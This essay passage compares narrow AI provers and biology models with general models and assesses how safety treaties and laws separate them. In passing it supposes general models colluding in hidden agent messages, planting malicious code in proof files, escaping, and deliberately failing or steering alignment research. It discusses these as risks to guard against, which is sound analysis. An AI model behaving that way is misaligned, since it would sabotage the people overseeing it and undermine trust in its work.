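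Specialised provers were still competitive at this point. Ju and colleagues list Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, which reached gold standard at the same IMO by combining a fine-tuned prover with search and some informal reasoning. AxiomProver, from a company that works only on mathematics, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, the contest behind PutnamBench. But AxiomProver accepts problems in ordinary language and translates them into Lean itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This makes it less narrow than AlphaProof, which received its problems in Lean.

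General models were less impressive on research problems at first. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, on 700 open problems from the Erdős collection. Only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

A few months later, Tsoukalas and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of system on nine Erdős problems that the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had solved. A basic agent, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs and Lean reported the errors, solved all nine, while AlphaProof on its own solved none. If anything, the choice of problems should have favoured AlphaProof, because the full version could call it. But the basic agent solved none when the researchers replaced its model with a smaller Gemini, so a general model had to be very capable to outperform AlphaProof.

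AlphaProof still helped a little as a tool. When the researchers added it to the basic agent, results were about the same on four of the six problems they compared in detail, and the agent was more efficient on the other two. They concluded that the field was moving from specialised trained systems toward simple programs that call general models in a loop.

By the autumn, general models were producing mathematics on a larger scale. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Most came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing power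 as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model usually got a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's story. The same month, Google published six papers by Cogentic, a system of agents based on Gemini 4. One paper improves a 1992 guarantee on how quickly an algorithm can factor large numbers, and the agents found the proof with no human input after the first prompt, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of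 the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reported that agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

### How far general models lead on the same problems

The *h1* paper, by Moalla and colleagues, gives the fullest comparison of provers. It tests general models inside a very simple program, which gives the model Lean tools and keeps it working but has no instructions for breaking up a problem. If a submitted proof fails the final check, another call to a language model summarises what happened, and the work continues from there until a proof passes or the money runs out.

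Two of their test sets include results from models trained specifically to write Lean proofs. One is a random sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. The other, FATE-X, has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

| System | Research conjectures solved | FATE-X problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 50 | No score given |
| Leanstral 1.5, Mistral's Lean model | No score given | 34 |
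| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | 64 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 | 73 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | 78 | 90 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is a cheap model that anyone can download. It matched AlphaProof's 50 conjectures with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, even though a configuration error had switched off the summaries between attempts.

These scores don't settle whether broad training is the better way to build a prover. Moalla and colleagues took the scores of AlphaProof and Leanstral from other publications instead of running the systems with the same amount of computing. AlphaProof's network is also small and dates from 2024. A fairer test would train a new narrow prover with as much computing as a current general model gets, but this would be expensive, and the developer would have to recover the cost from mathematics alone.

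General models may also have read solutions to some of the test problems. Moalla and colleagues can't measure how much this helped, but it can't explain all of the models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 IMO and solved all six of that year's problems in h1, at about $8 each. The researchers also tried it on 236 problems listed as open, and it settled eight.

Most of the paper compares h1 with more elaborate programs built around the same general models. On five Erdős problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average cost of $121 per success, while the full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in 76% at $317. On a sixth, about sums of numbers written in base 3 and base 4, all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time, while AlphaProof Nexus succeeded half the time. Across all six problems, AlphaProof Nexus leads by 72% to 69%. h1 also did worse on a theorem in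 group theory, failing eleven times with Claude Opus 4.7 at a total cost of $6,000. A rival program using the same model proved the theorem by dividing it into 32 parts. h1 later proved it with a newer model.

Some specialisation remains in h1, because its tools work only with Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the FATE-X problems when run in Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and 83 when run in h1. The specialised software makes the general model better at proofs without removing any of its other knowledge, so this kind of specialisation does not reduce takeover risk.

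The unequal comparison is the relevant one for replacement, because mathematicians have to choose between the systems that exist. A mathematician who used only AlphaProof for safety reasons could prove 50 of those research conjectures instead of 78.

### The part that stayed narrow

Lean remained in use as general models took over the proving. Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean because a written version would be too long for anyone to check, as Hindustan Times explains. Two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved to reject invalid arguments. They ran the checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code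 in the original files could not interfere. This precaution makes sense for any proof from a system that nobody fully trusts.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work together with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that recent models' reliance on tools such as code interpreters vindicated him, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's gold-medal model fit his view poorly, since it used no such tools. The results of 2026 fit it better, because the longest proofs would be hard to trust if Lean had not checked them. But his argument supports combining a network with a symbolic checker, and a general network can use the checker as well as a specialised one.

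This weakens one of the main reasons to prefer AlphaProof, because Lean can check a proof by Claude just as well. But Lean doesn't check what a general model does while it looks for a proof. Moalla and colleagues note that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Checking the final proof doesn't show what the agents wrote in those messages.

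The same result shows a limit of the checking itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the proof in its written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping a record of the whole process behind a mathematical result, including the tools, the human help and the drafts. Such records would also help anyone looking for signs of collusion in large groups of agents.

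### Why general systems keep gaining ground

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted something like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to proposals such as Karnofsky's for AI that only advises. He gave two reasons why agents would outcompete tools, and the first is economic. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a business that lets the system act directly will be faster and cheaper than its competitors.

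His second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can decide which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to abandon an unproductive line of thought, while a passive system is limited to what its designers chose for it. Gwern expected the methods that let an agent act in the world to improve its learning and reasoning too, so designers who wanted only a good tool would end up building an agent.

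The *h1* experiments support the second reason. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems when the model could choose among all its tools, and 49 when it had no tools for searching and testing. Models also did well when they could decide how to approach a proof and when to change course. Successful attempts ran for up to 95 hours.

However, this argument favours agents over passive tools, but doesn't directly favour broad systems over narrow ones. AlphaProof is also an agent that selects which branches of a proof to explore. Gwern's reasoning would lead a company to give a prover more control over its own work, which could happen entirely inside Lean. Explaining why general models overtook AlphaProof also requires a reason why breadth helps.

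Bengio and colleagues, who favour narrow systems for safety reasons, accept that broad training can make a system better at individual tasks, because knowledge from one field carries over to others. Mathematics seems to be a good example, since most of it exists only in ordinary language, in papers and textbooks that AlphaProof's search could not consult. A prover limited to Lean could not have used the theorem that Ju and colleagues' agent found in the literature unless somebody had already translated it into Lean.

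Carlsmith points to the cost of specialised systems. A company that relies on them has to design and train one for each job, and another when the job changes. A general model spreads its training cost over all its uses. Once it exists, each proof costs only the computing needed to produce it, which is why the $8 IMO solutions are so hard to compete with. This is also the main reason to doubt that narrow systems could lead companies to stop building general ones, because even a perfect theorem prover would replace only a small part of what their customers pay for.

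### Biology

Specialised models have remained more competitive in biology. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation would affect processes such as gene activity. It matched or beat the best competing model in 24 of 26 tests of this kind. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, reported in February 2026 that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins.

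These tests compared specialised models only with each other, so the scores show that specialised models are improving quickly, but not how far ahead of general models they are. A useful test would have AlphaFold 3 and a leading general model predict the same newly solved structures, running the general model both with and without specialised tools. Without such a comparison, general models' progress in mathematics is a reason not to assume that specialised models will stay ahead in biology.

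General models will probably take longer to replace specialised ones in biology than in mathematics. Lean can check a proof in seconds, so a general model can practise on millions of problems, whereas checking a predicted protein structure may take months in a laboratory. Biological data also consist largely of coordinates and sequences, and training mostly on text gives a model no particular advantage in using them.

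But even where specialised models remain better at their own tasks, general models can use them to do research. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had several copies of GPT-4o play the members of a research team, with occasional guidance from a human scientist. The agents decided to modify existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, so that they would bind to newer variants of the virus. They had one protein model suggest mutations, a version of AlphaFold predict how each nanobody would attach to the virus, and a third program estimate how strongly it would bind. People then made 92 of the designs in a laboratory, and two showed promising binding to the newer variants.

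AlphaFold predicted protein structures better than GPT-4o, which was better at deciding what to do with them. When a general agent uses a protein model this way, a better protein model makes the agent more useful, which gives people another reason to build and buy general agents. Specialised models could therefore remain the best at their own tasks indefinitely without lowering the risk from general ones.

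The best argument for specialised systems comes from Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, she argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main thing holding back cancer research. Researchers need better data on how the disease behaves in patients, and clinical trials, which take years however clever the drug's designer is. She thinks specialised tools aimed at these problems would help patients more than a general system smarter than any human.

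The nanobody project partly supports her argument. The agents produced their designs quickly, but people still had to make and test them, and a molecule that binds to a virus in a laboratory is still far from being a medicine. The general agents did useful work in choosing and combining the tools. But her argument does suggest that patients would lose less than mathematicians without such agents, because a faster designer would still have to wait for the same trials. For governments considering limits on general AI, this would be more useful to know than the scores of any protein model.

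### A prover for alignment research

A narrow prover might also reduce risk without replacing general models, by helping researchers make them safe. In a part of alignment research often called agent foundations, researchers try to define precisely what it means for a system to have goals or to accept correction, and to prove theorems about such systems. A much better prover would speed up this work without giving anyone a system that can plan in the outside world. It would also help more as it improved, whereas progress in general AI usually makes the alignment problem more urgent.

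One objection is that proving theorems is only part of the work. Researchers in agent foundations spend much of their time looking for the right definitions, and a system like AlphaProof can't determine whether a definition captures what they mean by "goal". Supporters accept this but reply that proofs are a necessary step, and that trying to prove things about a definition is a good way to find its flaws.

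Methods for building better provers may also improve general models, and this worry is harder to answer. OpenAI's use of one reinforcement-learning system for both mathematics and agents suggests that the methods transfer well. A careful project could keep its techniques secret and let only selected researchers use the prover. But training a leading prover takes enormous computing power, which is easiest to get at the companies that are also building general models. Good ideas are likely to spread within those companies.

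Critics also doubt that an AI limited to mathematics could do enough to matter. Nobody has identified a theorem whose proof would stop a careless company from building a dangerous agent. Formal verification of software comes closest to an answer. If a prover could show that the programs running banks and power stations had no exploitable flaws, an escaped agent would find much less to break into. However, someone would have to state correctly what "no exploitable flaws" means for each program, and people easily get this wrong. In the CLEVER audit, about half of the reference specifications were judged to be arguably wrong. Even if the programs were verified, attackers could still deceive the people who operate them.

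Alignment researchers can now get most of their proofs from general models such as Claude or GPT and check them in Lean, so a separate narrow prover is most valuable to someone who believes that general models might deliberately sabotage alignment research. Such a model could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could steer researchers toward true but useless theorems, or deliberately fail to prove the ones that matter. There is no evident reason AlphaProof would do either, but it would be unable to prove many theorems that the general model could.

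## How safety proposals and laws separate narrow from general systems

Companies are unlikely to give up general models just because narrow ones are safer. Governments could restrict general models without restricting narrow ones, but the law would have to define the difference. Several AI safety researchers have drafted rules that draw this distinction, and the European Union already has a legal definition of a general-purpose model. These texts show which systems experts consider safe enough to allow, and applying them to real models shows how well the definitions work.

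### An exception to a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want some of the strictest limits on AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They want a worldwide halt to work that leads toward superintelligence, but they would allow some narrow systems.

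Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if he could write the laws freely, he might make such an exception for AI systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on internet text, or to the level where they started talking or planning. He would have dropped the exception if it made a ban harder to achieve. AlphaFold fits his description well, since it learned from sequences and structures and can't write sentences.

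The treaty text that accompanies the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is less specific. It lets an international agency approve exceptions for "self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities" that the agency's head considers safe. It doesn't mention AlphaFold among these examples, though AlphaFold could presumably qualify as medical technology. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes Soares as saying that people could keep self-driving cars, AI for medical research and "even chatbots". Chatbots run on general-purpose models, so Soares would allow some general systems. He mainly wants to stop companies from building much more capable ones.

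MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how a very careful project might build a medical AI. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. The developers would then train a new system on those facts, so that it learned nothing about human psychology or programming. They would not use the papers themselves, because papers mention the wider world and contain many clues about the people who wrote them. At the first warning sign, they would stop instead of adjusting the system until the sign disappeared.

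This resembles the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to train a narrow system on data from a safe general one, but MIRI is much less confident that it would work. MIRI expects a medical AI to become generally intelligent if developers push it far enough, because medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world". MIRI would rather nobody tried, and says it would trust at most about ten people to run the project.

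MIRI's argument seems stronger for medicine than for protein structures, because facts about treatments involve patients and doctors even after careful translation, while atomic coordinates contain very little information about people. Nobody has measured how capable a medical model could become before it inferred facts about people, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

MIRI also lists subjects that would probably make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. They include programming, AI research, human psychology, game theory and decision theory. This list is a reason to worry more about AlphaProof, which learned from code and writes it, than about AlphaFold.

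### A limit on computation

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the idea of a halt into a detailed agreement. They work on MIRI's technical governance team. Their main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
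| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and computation is easier to measure. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

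The limit can easily catch a narrow model. Evo 2, the genome model, has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the network. The total is therefore about

$$6\times(4\times10^{10})\times(9.3\times10^{12})\approx2.2\times10^{24}$$

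This is more than twice the limit. Scher and colleagues put the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, so both models exceed the limit and their totals are similar. A general language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of web text, would need only about 8 × 10²². The agreement would allow this smaller language model with monitoring, but prohibit Evo 2 unless its developers obtained an exception.

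Training computation can't separate narrow models from general ones because the formula counts the amount of data, regardless of what the data describe. Processing a trillion letters of DNA takes as much computation as processing a trillion tokens of conversation. AlphaProof could also be close to the limit. Its main reinforcement learning took 80,000 chip-days, or about 7 × 10²³ operations if each chip averaged 10¹⁴ per second, and newer chips can run several times faster.

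The agreement deals with this problem by allowing exceptions. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement, could grant them for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. The developer could then train above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or expect approval by default in the monitored range. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body, and either country could veto an exception. In the treaty draft by Yudkowsky and Soares, an exception would need approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council.

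Neither text defines what makes an activity safe, so the people granting exceptions would have to draw the line between narrow and general themselves. To do this well for Evo 2, an inspector would have to check much the same things as the four conditions for a narrow system:

- what the training data contain, and whether the network started from an earlier model
- what the training rewards
- what the model can take in and put out
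- what other software will do with its outputs

The agreement would let inspectors do some of this, since developers in the monitored range would have to hand over their code and give supervised access to all their training data. A genome model's data looks fairly easy to check. A program could confirm that the files contain only the letters used for DNA, but a dishonest developer could encode English text by using four of those letters for each character, so the inspector should also compare samples with known genomes. A prover's data would be much harder to check, because mathematical writing and code can mention almost anything.

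Research rules raise a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues allow and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This exemption probably covers better ways of predicting protein structures. Whether it covers reinforcement learning for theorem provers is less clear, since OpenAI used the same system for mathematics and for general agents. The earlier treaty draft is stricter because it restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, whatever its intended use.

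### Judging the system itself

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes regulating AI systems mainly by what they can do. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His list resembles the three ingredients that Bengio and colleagues describe, but he treats generality as a separate property rather than as part of intelligence.

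A developer whose system had all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody could prove the developer was careless. Developers could avoid this by showing an approved auditor that their system was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre defines "narrow" as having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that the developers specifically trained the system for. He also proposes safety rules that depend on how many of the properties a system has:

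| Properties at a high level | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval of a safety plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, including a permanent off switch |

Aguirre classifies AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality. It takes no actions of its own, so it should need no permission for training. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy but also narrow. AlphaProof would probably fall in the same category as AlphaFold, because its many-step work happens inside Lean and Aguirre counts autonomy only when actions matter in the real world.

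His examples also show that the word "generality" is ambiguous. He lists MuZero as strong in generality. This DeepMind system learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. Its learning method is general, but a network trained with it on Go can play only Go. A regulator would have to decide whether to classify the method or the trained network, and the network's abilities matter more for takeover risk.

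Like the MIRI agreement, Aguirre's plan limits computation, but its cap of 10²⁷ operations is about 450 times what Evo 2 needed. It counts computation more strictly, however. The total includes data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied training data, so that developers can't avoid the cap by copying a big model into a small one. The computation used to train Gemini would presumably count toward AlphaProof's total, because Gemini prepared AlphaProof's practice problems. The same would apply to a medical model trained on facts extracted by a general model. The rule would therefore penalise one of the more promising ways to keep a narrow model's data clean, unless regulators exempted data they had inspected.

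In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) propose a main test based on agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning, which they together call "Property X", rather than on breadth. Under their proposal, regulators would first identify highly capable systems, then evaluate how much of Property X each one had. Matteucci and colleagues rate AlphaFold "None/Low" because it has no agency, does no long-term planning and works in a narrow domain.

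Their other ratings show how much this test depends on judgement. ChatGPT gets "Low/Medium", while CICERO, a Meta system that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, gets "Medium" despite playing only one game. CICERO's rating makes sense, since negotiation requires a model of what other people want. But Gato, a small DeepMind model that imitated examples of many different tasks, gets "High", even though it was far less capable than ChatGPT and much worse at planning than today's agents built on chatbots. Matteucci and colleagues expect experts to agree broadly on such ratings, but they didn't test this, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure Property X directly.

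All of these proposals would probably allow AlphaFold, even though some come from people who think more advanced AI could kill everyone. This agreement is some evidence that AlphaFold's design is about as far from dangerous as a useful AI system gets. But the proposals rely on similar arguments about agency and power, and none reports an experiment on a narrow system, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

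### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets specific rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product by other developers. Providers must document their models, among other duties, and face stricter rules if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

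The phrase "significant generality" is open to interpretation, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Their rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude specialised models, such as those that transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather, even if their training exceeds that threshold.

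The transcription model in the speech example produces text and may have needed a lot of computing, but it falls outside the definition because it does only one kind of job. AlphaProof also produces text for a single purpose, so it would probably fall outside too. The case for excluding Evo 2 is even stronger, because its output is DNA. This approach avoids the mistake of treating every large model as general. However, it judges a model by the tasks it performs competently, which may not reveal everything it has learned, so a prover made from a language model could be classed as narrow.

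The US government took a different approach in its 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was only 10²³. The order therefore treated this kind of narrow model as more worrying than a general model trained with the same number of operations.

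The reason was misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain of steps from a malicious intention to a pathogen's genome, a live organism and its release. A genome model could help with one of these steps. Aguirre also addresses this concern, suggesting stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. Some biosecurity researchers would instead restrict access to the most dangerous new data on pathogens, which would limit what such models could learn without restricting their size.

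| Rule | How it would treat Evo 2 |
|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Prohibited without an exception |
| Aguirre's tiers | Probably no permission needed for training, but stricter rules if it is expert in virology |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| 2023 US order, now revoked | Above the reporting threshold |

These results differ partly because the rules have different purposes. A government worried about both takeover and biological weapons would need a separate test for each, since a model can easily pass one and fail the other.

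### Changes after approval

The main objection to all these lines is that a system can cross them after a regulator has approved it. Further training can give a biological model knowledge that its developers left out, and new tools can let a prover act outside mathematics.

Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this by counting fine-tuning as training and prohibiting further training runs above 10²³ operations. But much less training can change what a system does, as the 100 examples that restored Goedel-Prover's tool use showed. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/50,000 of the level at which the agreement requires any approval. The training limits wouldn't cover added tools at all, because tools don't change the model's parameters. The agreement's chip monitoring is also meant mainly to detect training, and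 Scher and colleagues warn that dangerous uses of finished models would be much harder to detect.

The EU guidelines also use computation to measure changes to a model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but fine-tuning Goedel-Prover took far less than a third of the original model's computation.

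Aguirre's wording is better suited to the problem. He counts a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it so, and as passive only if it would remain passive after modest changes. He also tells regulators to assume that users will remove any removable safeguards from widely available models. Matteucci and colleagues want equal scrutiny throughout a system's life, including tests after release. Neither proposal defines how much effort counts as easy or modest, but regulators could estimate this by paying engineers to try to widen a system's scope and recording the effort required.

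A regulator could also approve a particular configuration of a model instead of the model itself. The approval would cover one set of parameters, one output format and one list of tools, and changing any of them would require a new check. This could work for a prover that runs on its developer's own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download. For a downloadable model, the regulator would have to judge before release how far other people could widen its scope. AlphaFold 2 would do well in such a test, while a prover built from a general language model would do badly, even if people had only ever used it for proofs.
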